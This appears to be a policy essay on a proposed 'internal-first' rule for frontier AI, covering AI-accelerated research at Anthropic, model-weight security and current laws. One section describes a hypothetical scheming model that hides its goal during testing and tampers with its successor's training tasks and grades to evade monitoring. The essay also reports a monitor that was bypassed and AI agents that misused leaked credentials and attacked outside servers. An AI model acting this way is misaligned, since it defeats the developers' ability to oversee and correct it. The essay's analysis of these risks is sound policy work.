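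The public part of the study relies mainly on AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. The original index, from the research group Epoch AI, combines many benchmarks into one score, which can keep rising after models have reached the maximum on some of them. Anthropic's version includes internal benchmarks, so its scores aren't directly comparable with the public ones.

METR plotted models' scores over time and compared the slope since October 2025 with the slope from March 2024 to October 2025. The plot includes snapshots of internal models, including an early version of Mythos Preview from late February 2026 and a model labelled "Model 4" from late September. METR dated each snapshot by when most Anthropic employees could use it. The table gives the later slope as a multiple of the earlier one.

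| Estimate | Multiple of the earlier rate |
|---|---|
| Main analysis of AECI | 1.9 |
| 95% confidence interval for the main analysis | 1.5 to 2.8 |
| Range across other ways of doing the analysis | 1.1 to 2.9 |
| Models from all developers included | 1.4 |
| METR's overall judgement for well-specified tasks | About 2, though 1.3 or 3 would not be surprising |

The main figure means that Anthropic made nearly as much progress in one year as it would have made in two at the old rate. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause this. It thinks factors other than AI played a large part in late 2025, and guesses that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration by October 2026.

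The finding is somewhat more credible because it went against expectations. Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that METR's team had not expected substantial acceleration, and that the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had predicted a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year.

### What the public heard in August

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy has a threshold for this kind of acceleration. According to Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, progress must be twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to research, and the speedup must plausibly come from AI automating research rather than from more compute or other inputs.

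Anthropic's public risk report in August described a significant speed-up from AI, but one still below a factor of two. According to Brinsa, the private version was less definite, putting the central estimate just below two and adding that the true figure might plausibly be higher. From numbers in that version, METR calculated that one leading indicator implied a speed-up by a factor of 1.97.

METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risks from Anthropic's mid-July models were low. But METR thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. In early November, Anthropic wrote in its filing to sell shares to the public that it "may imminently meet" the threshold for dramatic acceleration. Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the review, thinks Anthropic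 had already met that threshold.

An estimate of 1.97 is consistent with a statement that the figure is below two. But outsiders waited almost three months to learn how close the figure was to two, and they would have waited longer if Anthropic had not given METR access.

### How firm is the estimate?

Readers can't check METR's conclusion because Anthropic, which could remove any non-public information, removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) adds that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations. Not everyone on the team agreed with the headline figure. Sam McCandlish, Anthropic's responsible scaling officer, accepted that the redactions made the work harder to check, but argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could show other companies how to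 go faster.

The confidence interval in the main analysis also understates the uncertainty, because it covers error in each model's score but not the choice of which models to include. METR's other analyses make different assumptions about how task difficulty is distributed, and most of them fit the data about equally well. Their lowest estimate, 1.1, would mean hardly any acceleration. Anthropic may also have had an unusually slow stretch before late 2025, which would make an ordinary recovery look like a speed-up.

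Data from the public models alone fit steady progress with a single jump when Mythos Preview arrived. Adding the newer internal models makes that explanation less plausible, as Mowshowitz notes, and raises the estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9. The best published evidence that AI research is accelerating therefore comes from models the public cannot use.

The choice of index also matters. Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* reports that outside estimates put Mythos Preview on the existing trend of Epoch AI's index, while on Anthropic's index it represented about six months of progress in two months. Todd's best guess is that Anthropic's index contains more coding and agent tasks. If so, it may overstate general progress while tracking the skills most useful for AI research.

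Progress has also sped up before, probably without much help from AI. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* finds that the best score on the public index began rising about 90% faster in April 2024, roughly when developers turned to reasoning models and more reinforcement learning. METR later found that even the AI tools of early 2025 made experienced software developers 19% slower. A new training method could also have produced some of the recent acceleration. METR's 80% figure is an attempt to separate these causes, but it is the weakest of the study's main numbers because Anthropic redacted the reasons for it.

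### From doubled progress to tenfold labour

Cotra explains that if AI has doubled the rate of progress, it must have sped up researchers by much more. Capability in this calculation depends on training compute multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms, so on a logarithmic scale their growth rates, *c* for compute and *a* for algorithms, add up. If compute keeps growing at its old rate, doubling the total from *a* + *c* to 2*a* + 2*c* requires algorithms to improve at a rate of 2*a* + *c*, which is 2 + *c*/*a* times as fast as before. That comes to 2.5 times if compute used to contribute half as much as algorithms, and 3 times if it contributed equally. Cotra widens the range to between 2 and 3 because the size of the speed-up and AI's share of it are uncertain.

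Finding better algorithms takes both labour and compute for experiments. If the two matter equally, and experiment compute has not sped up, the rate of discovery rises with the square root of labour, so reaching 2 to 3 times the old rate takes 4 to 9 times the labour. Each improvement also makes the next one harder to find, so sustaining the faster pace takes still more labour, which Cotra tentatively puts at about ten times the original amount. Cotra compares this to each researcher living through ten days for every day that passes outside. Hiring ten times as many people would not be equivalent, because they would get in one another's way.

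In informal Slack polls in October, Anthropic's staff estimated that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. Cotra finds the match surprisingly good, but METR treated the polls as very loose evidence. People have often misjudged how much AI helps them. In a survey METR (2026) published in May, the typical respondent reported working three times as fast but producing only 1.4 to 2 times as much value. METR's own staff, who knew about past gaps between perceived and measured gains, gave the lowest estimates of value.

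The gain has become difficult to measure accurately. METR (2026) reported in February that its newer experiment was giving unreliable results, mainly because more developers refused to take part if it meant working without AI. Those who refuse probably gain the most from AI, so their absence makes the measured gain too small.

### What still slows the loop

Cotra's model also shows why fast coding doesn't translate directly into fast progress. Under the same assumptions, with no extra compute, ten times the labour makes discoveries only about 3.2 times as fast, and doubling the labour makes them about 41% faster. Brinsa's practical explanation is that however quickly staff set up an experiment, they may have to wait for a training run to finish, and the results may be useless.

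The need for human judgement is the other limit. People have to decide which experiments are worth running and what to do next when a clean result doesn't make that obvious. METR reports that AI can't yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training entirely on its own, though researchers saw "signs of life" that this might change soon. One Anthropic employee said hiring was probably the biggest factor in the speed-up, and the company had no internal consensus on how much of it came from AI.

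These limits explain how staff could feel 12 times faster while models improved only twice as fast, but they don't show that the loop is about to stall. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) notes that progress sped up without faster growth in training compute, and that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. Anthropic redacted the analysis of the bottlenecks, so outsiders can't judge that finding either. Cotra calculates that a naive extrapolation, in which the acceleration compounds, leads to superintelligence within a year. That would require models to overcome the remaining limits almost as fast as they meet them, and nobody has yet shown that they can.

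Sound figures on how much of a developer's computing power goes to internal research are hard to find. METR planned to check how Anthropic divided its compute between capabilities and safety, but Anthropic dropped the check midway, before METR had reached any conclusion. The forecaster Peter Wildeford, whom Mowshowitz quotes, estimates that AI companies use their models with something like 10,000 times more compute than ordinary users. That estimate is too rough to support a policy, and it doesn't measure how much of the total goes to research. If the share is large, a developer gains a lot by using a model that nobody else has, even for a few weeks.

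### How far behind is the public?

The release gap is the difference between a developer's best internal model and its best public one. Brinton calculated it from METR's chart by comparing Anthropic's internal and public scores for each day from late February to late September 2026. The average gap was about 5 AECI points, or 5.4 when the calculation accounts for the period when Fable was unavailable. This suggests that the government's suspension widened the gap slightly.

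At the invented rate of 1.5 points a month, 5 points would be a little over three months of progress, and at 3 points a month, about seven weeks. A mandatory 90-day internal period would by itself create a gap of 4.5 points at the slower rate and 9 points at the faster one. The 4.5-point gap is close to what Brinton found with no rule in force.

Brinton's figure may not be typical, because it covers one company over seven months in which that company withheld an unusually capable model. The scores are also imprecise. On Epoch AI's separate scale, for example, the confidence interval for Google's Gemini 3 Pro is almost seven points wide. Averaging over many days reduces some of the error, but it can't correct a bias in the index's scores for newer models.

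The chart's dates can make the gap between internal and outside access look too small or too large. The chart counts an internal model from the day most employees could use it, but the researchers building its successor may have had it earlier, which would make the gap that matters for research wider. However, Anthropic's partners got Mythos Preview in April, about two months before the public got Fable 5, so the gap was much smaller for them.

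Brinton worries that this lag reduces transparency and intensifies the AI race, and proposes a public-first rule to remedy it. A waiting period before new models are used in research could also close the gap.

### A misaligned model that trains its successor

Stix and colleagues describe two ways in which AI research out of public view could end in disaster. In one, a developer unknowingly uses a scheming model to automate its AI research. Suppose Heron had acquired a goal its developers never intended and had hidden it during testing. As a research assistant, Heron might write some of its successor's training tasks and grade the successor's answers. Small changes to the tasks or grades could pass the goal on or make the successor harder to monitor. Staff who were pleased with Heron's work would give the successor wider access, and the successor could then influence the next model in the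 same way.

Stix and colleagues add that a company might replace some of its safety researchers with such a system, and the people most likely to notice the problem would then no longer be checking for it.

The failures reported in 2026 fall well short of this. The closest parallel is at OpenAI, where agents running one unreleased model used keys that agents running another model had left behind, but neither group was shaping the other's training. Anthropic's monitors found only clumsy attempts to get around restrictions in real use. If models can't yet handle the most important parts of training alone, people still have a chance to catch tampering in those parts.

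That protection weakens as automation advances. A researcher who tests ten times as many ideas can't read ten times as much code, so other models do more of the checking. Monitoring might not make up for this, since METR's best attack on Anthropic's system got past it almost every time. The type of internal use matters more here than its length. Three months of drafting contracts would give Heron little chance to influence its successor, but a week of writing training tasks might be enough.

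### Power that builds up in one company

In the other scenario, the model may be perfectly obedient. AI researchers are an AI company's scarcest and most valuable workers, so the first company to automate their work can pull further ahead and use its better models to extend the lead. Stix and colleagues call this a "winner takes all" dynamic. They expect a company in that position to cut back external releases for competitive advantage, and to keep some of its best systems internal for as long as it uses them. It could then accumulate economic and political power without governments noticing until it was too late to respond. This could disrupt democratic institutions, gradually or suddenly.

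Parts of this 2025 forecast have proved correct. Anthropic has an internal model that it doesn't plan to release, and it redacted METR's evidence because the details might help its rivals speed up. That reason for secrecy is understandable, and Stix and colleagues predicted it. But Anthropic has kept releasing strong models, which it has to do if it wants customers to pay for its research. Governments can also still intervene, as the suspension of Fable 5 showed. And an internal model's lead of 5 index points over a company's public models doesn't measure the company's lead over its rivals, whose internal models are also hidden.

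An internal-first rule would apply to all of these companies, so it would not necessarily help the leader against the others. But it would put everyone outside these companies further behind, and it would give a company that wanted to keep a model for its own research a legal reason to do so.

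## Does keeping a model internal protect its weights?

Keeping a model internal gives its weights some protection, because the developer doesn't need the extra copies and outside connections required to serve customers. But weights can be stolen as soon as training produces them, and an unreleased model is an attractive target because outsiders have no legitimate way to use it. An internal-first rule would keep models unreleased for longer, so its effect on theft depends mostly on how well developers guard them during the extra weeks.

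*Securing AI Model Weights*, by the American research organisation RAND (2024), explains why the weights are the part most worth stealing. Training reportedly cost $78 million for GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, but running a finished model costs less than half a cent per thousand tokens, the fragments of words that models process. A thief with the weights would also need to know the model's architecture, which the weights might reveal. The thief could then run the model without filters or monitoring, and the developer could not switch the copy off.

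### What each stage adds

RAND considers five environments in which a developer has to protect a model. The table adds publication of the weights as a sixth.

| Stage | What it adds for a thief |
|---|---|
| Training | Checkpoints, and the engineers and servers that handle them |
| Research | More copies on research servers, including versions without safety training |
| Internal deployment | Staff accounts, and AI agents with credentials |
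| Release through an interface | Copies on more machines, and answers that rivals can use to imitate the model |
| Installation on another organisation's servers | A copy that the developer no longer guards |
| Publication of the weights | Nothing, because anyone can download them |

Employees can use a model without having access to its weights. Thousands of them can send Heron requests through software that returns only its answers, while a much smaller group has permission to copy the files. RAND's experts disagreed about how small that group must be. Some insisted on the low tens, while others thought such a limit unnecessary or unworkable. Brundage's *Why I'm Not a Security Doomer* points out that restricting access to weights makes it harder for some people to contribute to the work. An internal-first rule requires many staff to use the model, but few of them need its files, so a well-designed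 interface would remove much of the conflict between protecting the weights and letting staff do their work.

AI agents are a newer kind of insider. An agent that runs experiments needs credentials, and an attacker who hijacks the agent can use them. The agent may also misuse them on its own, as OpenAI's agents did in July. Anthropic's Frontier Safety Roadmap sets a goal of having central records of all critical development work by 1 January 2027 and using AI to search them for suspicious behaviour by both people and models.

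Customers who use a model through an interface never hold its weights. But serving them takes more machines, often owned by cloud companies, and *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments* argues that weights are no more secure than the companies that host them. Anthropic staff have disputed the charge in the title, but the general point is sound, and it also applies before release if a developer trains its models on rented machines.

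Release also lets rivals imitate a model through distillation, in which they collect large numbers of its answers and train their own models on them. Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) describes networks of fraudulent accounts that do this on an industrial scale. Early evidence suggests that the company's new defences have cut how much data these networks collect by around 90% to 99%.

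In a comment on *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), RogerDearnaley suggests that defences against imitation make it more important to guard the weights, because rivals who can't imitate a model may try to steal it instead. That reasoning applies even more strongly to an internal model, because outsiders can't collect its answers to imitate it and would have to steal it.

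The methods behind a model can also leak. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) notes that these are spread across code, documents and people's heads, and that a brief conversation or a glimpse of a screen can reveal some of them. Keeping the model internal does little to protect them, because the staff who know them can still reveal them outside work.

### RAND's five security levels

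For its 2024 report, RAND interviewed 32 experts and listed 38 ways to steal weights, from guessing passwords to bribing staff and breaking in with weapons. It then estimated which methods each of five classes of attacker could carry out. A system at a given security level (SL) can probably stop the corresponding class of attacker and any weaker ones.

| Level | Whom the system can probably stop |
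|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs, and hackers who attack targets at random |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making opportunistic or moderate efforts |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates, industrial spies and disgruntled employees |
| SL4 | Leading state-sponsored groups and intelligence agencies in most of their standard operations |
| SL5 | The most capable states in most of their top-priority operations |

SL2 requires developers to keep weights on servers and off local devices, but *Security*, a talk published by the research group FAR.AI, mentions researchers who still sometimes had weights on their laptops. SL3 adds defences against insiders and requires two independent layers of security. SL4 requires four layers, and SL5 requires eight.

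RAND wrote in 2024 that SL5 was "currently not possible" and would probably require help from the national security community. Its experts largely agreed about the lower levels but disagreed about the top two. Some thought the SL3 measures would stop anyone, and others thought no system could seriously hinder the most capable states. A developer that adopts every measure on the SL4 list may therefore still be vulnerable to the attackers those measures are meant to stop.

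### Where developers stand in 2026

*Closing the AI Security Gap*, an analysis from mid-2026, puts frontier companies at roughly SL3 on RAND's scale, meaning they could probably stop a criminal gang but not a determined intelligence agency. It credits Anthropic with some stronger measures, including allowing only approved programs to run and limiting how fast data can leave its network. Anthropic enforces the data limits through the network, whereas SL4 calls for hardware to enforce them.

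Companies' own claims are hard to place on RAND's scale. Anthropic's internal standard, ASL-3, is easily confused with RAND's SL3, but Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) explains that ASL-3 covers misuse as well as theft. In the October 2026 version of its roadmap, Anthropic says it hopes and expects to remain "highly protected against most attackers' attempts at stealing model weights", but can't promise a specific level of protection against future attackers.

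The clearest statements from other developers date from 2025. Google DeepMind's framework uses RAND's scale and recommends levels from about SL2 to SL4, depending on what a model can do. The company reported that it had implemented SL2. OpenAI said it had sufficiently minimised the risks but did not specify which attackers it could stop. xAI claimed to be protected against motivated attackers other than states, which would be close to SL3. We can't rank the companies because these claims are too vague and the estimate for 2026 is too broad.

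Simulated thefts would provide better evidence. In *Dario Amodei outlines AI policy suggestions, Anthropic’s internal safety efforts*, Deutscher (2026) reports that Amodei wants outside auditors to stage cyberattacks to test how well developers protect their weights.

### What intruders have reached

Known intrusions at leading developers have exposed information or let people use a model, but none is confirmed to have led to the theft of an unreleased model's weights. In 2023, a hacker reportedly got into OpenAI's internal messaging system and took information about the company's technology. Digital Watch's *Claude Mythos Preview sets new benchmark for AI capability* reports that in March 2026, a misconfigured system at Anthropic left nearly 3,000 unpublished files open to the public, including a draft post about Mythos.

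In the most serious reported case, an unauthorised group gained access to Mythos Preview through a contractor's access in April, on the day Anthropic announced its programme for partners. Being able to use the model is much less serious than having its weights, because Anthropic could still cut off the group's access. The case also supports keeping a model internal for longer, since the intruders got in through an outside organisation.

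RAND counts one, arguably two, irreversible leaks of a leading model's weights. The leaks involved a Meta model in 2023 and a Mistral model in 2024. In both cases, the developer had already shared the weights with some outsiders.

The lack of a confirmed theft from inside a company is only weak evidence of good security. Advanced attackers usually stay hidden for years, and national security experts told RAND that the public never hears about the vast majority of the most sophisticated state attacks. A spy who copied Heron's weights would have good reason to leave the original files intact and keep the theft secret.

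### Anthropic's six-week delay

On 30 November 2026, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the first and largest stage of training. The company wanted the extra weeks mainly to improve alignment and security, including "the security guarding its model weights", because it had decided that the next generation required better alignment and security than it had. Amodei wrote that no incident or credible suspicion of one had prompted the decision.

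The six-week pause applies only to pretraining, but some coverage described it as a pause in releases. Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, reported that the company was pausing the release of its latest model, and CNN ran a similar headline, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026). Anthropic had separately paused general releases because its filters against misuse were not good enough. It had also limited staff use of one frontier model while it continued testing.

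Delaying a model's release leaves its finished weights on the company's servers, whereas delaying pretraining means there are no weights to steal yet. Anthropic is using its pretraining delay partly to replace outside software with its own code, which makes the weights harder to steal through a flaw in a supplier's product. It is also moving more than 100 technical staff from capabilities work to alignment, security and related projects, according to *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026).

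The delay sets Anthropic back. ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026) reports Amodei's view that American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. But smaller-scale research continues and will recover some of the lost time. A commenter on StanislavKrym's post wondered whether Anthropic had just reached a natural gap between training runs.

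Anthropic will extend the delay if it isn't satisfied with its progress by January, but it will make that judgment itself. Its roadmap sets a target of 1 July 2027 for completing most of a long list of security improvements. If pretraining starts in January, the new weights will begin to exist almost six months before that date.

### More time for defenders or for thieves?

Suppose a thief has a 0.1% chance each day of stealing Heron's weights. Without the internal-first rule, the developer's researchers use Heron for 50 days before any outsider does, and the chance of theft over those days is 1 − 0.999^50, or 4.9%. The rule extends this period to 100 days, which raises the chance to 9.5%. If the developer halves the daily risk after the first 50 days, the chance over the full 100 days is still 7.2%.

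The weights could be stolen on those days even without the rule, and an earlier release would have added risks of its own. But the rule would make it more likely that a thief gets Heron before outside defenders have had a chance to use it, which could be harmful if Heron is good at hacking. *Closing the AI Security Gap* reports that the time from discovering a software flaw to confirming a way to exploit it has fallen from 9.7 months in 2022 to 10 hours. Unless the law exempted them, software maintainers like those who got Mythos Preview early would have to wait for Heron's help in finding such flaws before attackers do.

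During the compulsory period, the developer's security team could use Heron to look for holes in the company's security, then fix them before the company makes copies to serve customers. The team would need to do most of this early, because a stolen copy is worth the most at the start of the period. Amodei puts the American lead over Chinese models at no more than 6 to 12 months in most cases. A developer that far behind would gain 6 to 12 months by stealing Heron on its first day of use, but only 3 to 9 months by stealing it 90 days later.

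The one large security advantage of internal use is that the model doesn't have to be connected to the public. If Heron's weights fill 2 terabytes and each reply takes up 4 kilobytes, then 5,000 staff making 100 requests a day receive 2 gigabytes of replies a day. If the developer capped the data leaving Heron's servers at that amount, a thief would need 1,000 days to copy the weights out, even if replies used none of the allowance. A public service with a billion requests a day would need a daily cap of 4 terabytes, which would allow a thief to copy them out in half a day. RAND's experts disagreed sharply about whether such caps work without disrupting legitimate use, and agents that move large files would need a looser cap. But a tight cap is much easier to set while only staff use the model.

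A developer gets this advantage only if it isolates the model. Anthropic has built prototypes of isolated research environments and plans to run some models in isolation soon, but in May it doubted that isolated networks would be feasible within one to two years. Staff also want agents that can browse the web and work across the company's systems, and each connection gives an attacker another way in.

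A law could attach security conditions to internal use, such as letting only a few people copy the weights, capping outgoing data and having outside auditors simulate a theft. The conditions would have to cover every internal version. *Closing the AI Security Gap* warns that a developer may never evaluate some versions made for research, and a thief would probably prefer one without safety training. It proposes that internal models riskier than the company's best public one should have security roughly equivalent to SL4. If most developers are at about SL3, a law that imposed this standard immediately would stop them from using those models until their security improved.

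## What would a legal minimum add to existing law and practice?

None of the main American and European laws on frontier AI sets a minimum period of internal use before release. Several require large developers to assess the risks of using a model internally, but developers decide when staff get a model and how long to wait before releasing it to others. An internal-first rule would add a minimum period, but it would not require developers to run tests or read logs during that period unless it included those requirements too.

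### What the states require

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), known as SB 53, has been in force since January 2026. It covers models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, and its main duties apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million. These developers must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, which the law defines as risks of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. In the framework, they must explain how they manage the risks of internal use, including the risk that a model gets around oversight, and how they protect unreleased weights.

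California regulates internal use less strictly than release. A developer must publish a report on a new model by the day it releases the model, but not when its staff start using it. Instead, the developer must send the state's Office of Emergency Services a confidential summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, every three months or on another reasonable schedule it chooses. Heron's researchers start using the model on day 10 and partners get it on day 60, so the whole period of internal use could fall between two summaries.

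Developers must also comply with the frameworks they publish, so a company could already bind itself to a minimum. If Heron's developer promised in its framework that staff would use every new model for 30 days before release, California could seek a penalty for a release on day 29. The developer could withdraw the promise, but it would have to publish the change and a justification within 30 days.

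Under SB 53, giving an outsider a model mainly to develop or evaluate it does not count as deployment. An internal-first rule could copy that exemption, but the exemption would not cover organisations like Mythos Preview's partners, who wanted the model mainly to repair their own software.

Developers have 15 days to report a critical safety incident, but the definition is narrow. Stolen weights or a loss of control count only if somebody dies or is injured. A model that deceives its developer to evade monitoring counts only if the deception materially increases catastrophic risk. The break-in at Hugging Face injured nobody and apparently caused far less than $1 billion of damage, so OpenAI might not have had to report it under this law.

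The New York State Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) explains that an amendment in March added the quarterly summaries to match California's. New York is somewhat stricter, since its regulator must approve any other schedule and developers must report critical incidents within 72 hours. Developers must also file a statement with their names, addresses, owners and contacts, though it need not list their models. The penalty for a first violation is at most $1 million, which is 0.2% of the minimum revenue that brings a developer under the law's main duties.

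Illinois followed in July 2026. Its law also takes effect in January 2027, and MeriTalk reports that developers' frameworks must cover how they govern internal use. From 2028, large developers will also need an independent audit every year. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) points out that neither California nor New York requires this. An auditor could check whether a developer had kept a promise about internal use only if the developer had made one.

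### What Europe requires

The EU's AI Act can be read to cover a model that never leaves the company. The Act applies when a provider puts an AI system into service, which includes supplying it "for own use". Kwon and Casper think this wording covers most internal deployment within the EU. They also think a company using Heron to build its next commercial model could not rely on the exemption for scientific research. These boundaries remain untested, and a model that staff use only in San Francisco might fall outside the Act until the company offers it in Europe.

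Developers can sign a Code of Practice to show that they comply with the Act's rules for general-purpose models. Signatories whose models pose systemic risk must assess that risk throughout a model's life and update their assessments when its capabilities change materially. But they must give regulators a detailed report on a model only when they place it on the market. For a model used only internally, regulators mainly get a high-level description of the developer's procedures and reports of any serious incidents.

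The code also lists staged access among the safety measures developers can choose. For example, a company might start with vetted users and widen access as it learns from monitoring them. This is the closest European rules come to regulating the order of a rollout, but the measure concerns outside access and sets no minimum time for any stage.

### What Washington has arranged

The federal government has relied on voluntary arrangements. President Trump's executive order of 2 June 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, told officials to design a framework through which developers could give the government access to powerful models for up to 30 days before giving them to other trusted partners. The order states that these provisions do not authorise mandatory licensing or preclearance, so a compulsory internal period that ended with an official's approval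 would need another legal basis, most likely an act of Congress.

The finished framework is not public. Mills reported in August that during the 30-day review, "employees would be limited from accessing models", which would stay in high-security environments with detailed access logs. Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*, infers that the limit applies to the developer's own staff, though the wording could also refer to government employees. If Nolan is right, the framework does the opposite of an internal-first rule, because it reduces staff use just before release.

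The review and a minimum period of internal use would also be hard to combine. Officials reportedly want to review models that are as close to launch-ready as possible, so the review comes late. If days with restricted staff access did not count towards Heron's 90 days of internal use, the review would have to come after those 90 days, and partners would get Heron on day 140 instead of day 110.

On 29 September, Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence (the president's preferred term for AI). *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the four layers of controls they accepted. The first layer monitors a model's capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, and keeps it from hacking other systems. An internal team checks that these controls work, an outside auditor also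 assesses them, and an independent board committee oversees everyone involved.

The accord has no legal force. Trump called it "morally binding", and Amodei, who has since outlined binding legislation, called it only "a start", as Basu (2026) reports in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*. But its controls apply during training, before an internal-first rule would take effect. They also cover the monitoring and oversight that such a rule would need for the internal deployment period to produce useful evidence.

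The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a broader bill before Congress, would require large developers to explain how they use risk assessments to decide whether to use a model internally, but its framework requirements do not cover how long that use should last. Any unauthorised access to weights and any loss of control would count as a critical incident, even if nobody was hurt. According to PolicyRisk's *HR9925*, the Secretary of Commerce could suspend internal use of a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk. Provisional orders could last about 45 days and final ones up to 90, with the option of renewal.

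LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) lists the bill as pending in committee, and it will lapse in early January 2027 unless this Congress passes it. If a future Congress reintroduced it, its limits on state law would also matter. PolicyRisk's summary indicates that the bill would bar states from creating new developer duties on risk transparency, outside auditing or incident reporting for catastrophic risks. States might still be able to require a waiting period, but perhaps not the reporting that would make it informative.

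### Three gaps that a clock would inherit

Kwon and Casper compared the European rules, the California and New York laws, and an earlier federal bill, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act. They found three gaps in how these cover internal deployment.

California and New York require developers to review a model's risks before they "use it extensively internally", but neither law defines "extensively", so it is unclear when the requirement applies. Heron might reach that point on day 10, when a few dozen researchers start using it to develop its successor, or on day 20, when the whole staff gets access. The earlier federal bill would require developers to take part in a government evaluation programme, but its ban on deploying a model without complying would apply only once the model left the developer's custody.

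Another gap is that the laws require assessments at fixed points, while an internal model can change continuously. Kwon and Casper imagine a model that a company assesses in January and then fine-tunes every day in February. By March it may be able to do much more, even though no single change was large enough to require a new disclosure. A company can also split an internal model into several variants that develop separately.

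The third gap is that regulators depend on developers to tell them which models exist. They may have the power to demand documents or even weights, but to use it they need to know which model to ask about. New York's register helps them find the companies, but not the companies' internal models.

An internal-first rule would close none of these gaps by itself, and each of them would make it harder to enforce.

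Most proposals for reform try to give regulators better information. Maheshwari and colleagues favour regular risk reports, and Americans for Responsible Innovation wants firms to disclose how they use AI in developing new models. Kwon and Casper set out several further options, without choosing among them:

- Duties could begin when a model does important work, has access to sensitive systems or runs with reduced safeguards, whatever the company calls that activity.
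- Developers could keep records of changes, evaluations and incidents for auditors or regulators to inspect.
- Regulators could receive the underlying evaluation data in confidence, instead of a summary.
- Penalties could include a ban on external release until the developer shows that it has complied with the rules on internal use.

The penalty in the last option comes close to an internal-first rule, except that release depends on what the developer shows it has done rather than how long it has waited. Each option has drawbacks. A rule based on what a model does relies on self-reporting, and a rule based on something easier to measure, such as the total computing power spent running the model, may not match the risk. Inspection requires officials who can understand the records and keep them secure. Kwon and Casper note that regulators of nuclear plants and medicines already handle confidential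 material of this kind, and that American nuclear plants have government inspectors on site.

There is still no public incident reporting at the federal level. Mills reported in September that the White House framework has no process for companies to report real-world incidents that models cause before release. Hugging Face would have learned nothing through the framework about the unreleased model that attacked its servers.

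### The argument for making it compulsory

An internal-first rule is worthwhile only if internal use finds faults that matter, competition is cutting that use short, a legal minimum would restore it, and the benefit of catching those faults outweighs the drawbacks of delay.

The claim that internal use exposes faults has the best support. Weeks of staff use exposed behaviour in Mythos Preview that a 24-hour review had missed. This shows that some internal use is valuable, but an argument for a 90-day minimum also needs evidence about the later weeks.

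Evidence that competition shortens the pre-release process is mixed. In April 2025, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had cut the time for safety testing from months to days. Testers had six months with GPT-4, while some had less than a week with a later model, o3. One person who had tested GPT-4 told the newspaper that some dangerous capabilities were discovered only two months into testing, which supports a longer period. OpenAI attributed the shorter times to more efficient and automated tests. The report also concerned testing, and staff can use a model for a long time before release even if its formal evaluation is short.

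Lobbying over the executive order suggests that companies place a high value on even a few weeks. A draft in May gave the government up to 90 days with a model, and some industry officials pushed for 14, according to BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026). The president signed a version with 30 days, which Politico called the industry's "latest victory", as quoted in Semafor's *Trump signs AI order after delay* (2026). Companies might object less to 90 days of required internal use, since they would keep control of the model and could use it in their own work.

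Competition can also lengthen internal use. Kwon and Casper, like Stix and colleagues, expect firms to keep some of their most capable systems to themselves. Companies have also sometimes slowed down. In the second half of 2026, OpenAI delayed GPT-6.1 Astra over safety concerns and Anthropic postponed training its next model. The pressure to shorten internal use is probably strongest for models that a company wants to sell quickly, such as a new version of a popular chatbot.

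Companies sometimes go ahead despite internal warnings, so lack of time is not always the problem. Basu mentions a New York Times report that OpenAI executives dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. Someone had also raised a concern about the flattering version of GPT-4o before the people in charge went ahead with it.

A legal minimum would ease one obstacle to restoring the lost time, which is that a cautious company loses customers if it waits alone. When every rival has to wait as well, none of them gains by releasing early. A statute would also avoid the questions under competition law that rivals might face if they agreed among themselves to delay their products. But a foreign company outside the law's reach could still release first. A company that would have used a model internally for six months might also come to treat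 90 days as enough.

### When is the delay worth it?

Without a rule, all of Heron's staff have access to the system for 40 days before any partner does. An internal-first rule would extend that to 90 days. Suppose staff have 500,000 interactions a day, as in the earlier example, and notice every fault that turns up. The table shows the chance of finding the fault in each period.

| How often the fault occurs | Found within 40 days | Found within 90 days | Gain in percentage points |
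|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1 million interactions | Almost 100% | Almost 100% | Almost 0 |
| 1 in 10 million | 86% | 99% | 12 |
| 1 in 30 million | 49% | 78% | 29 |
| 1 in 100 million | 18% | 36% | 18 |
| 1 in 1 billion | 2% | 4% | 2 |

The extra 50 days make little difference for common faults, which staff find anyway, or for very rare ones, which they will probably miss either way. The chance of finding a fault rises most, by 29 percentage points, for faults that occur about once in 31 million interactions.

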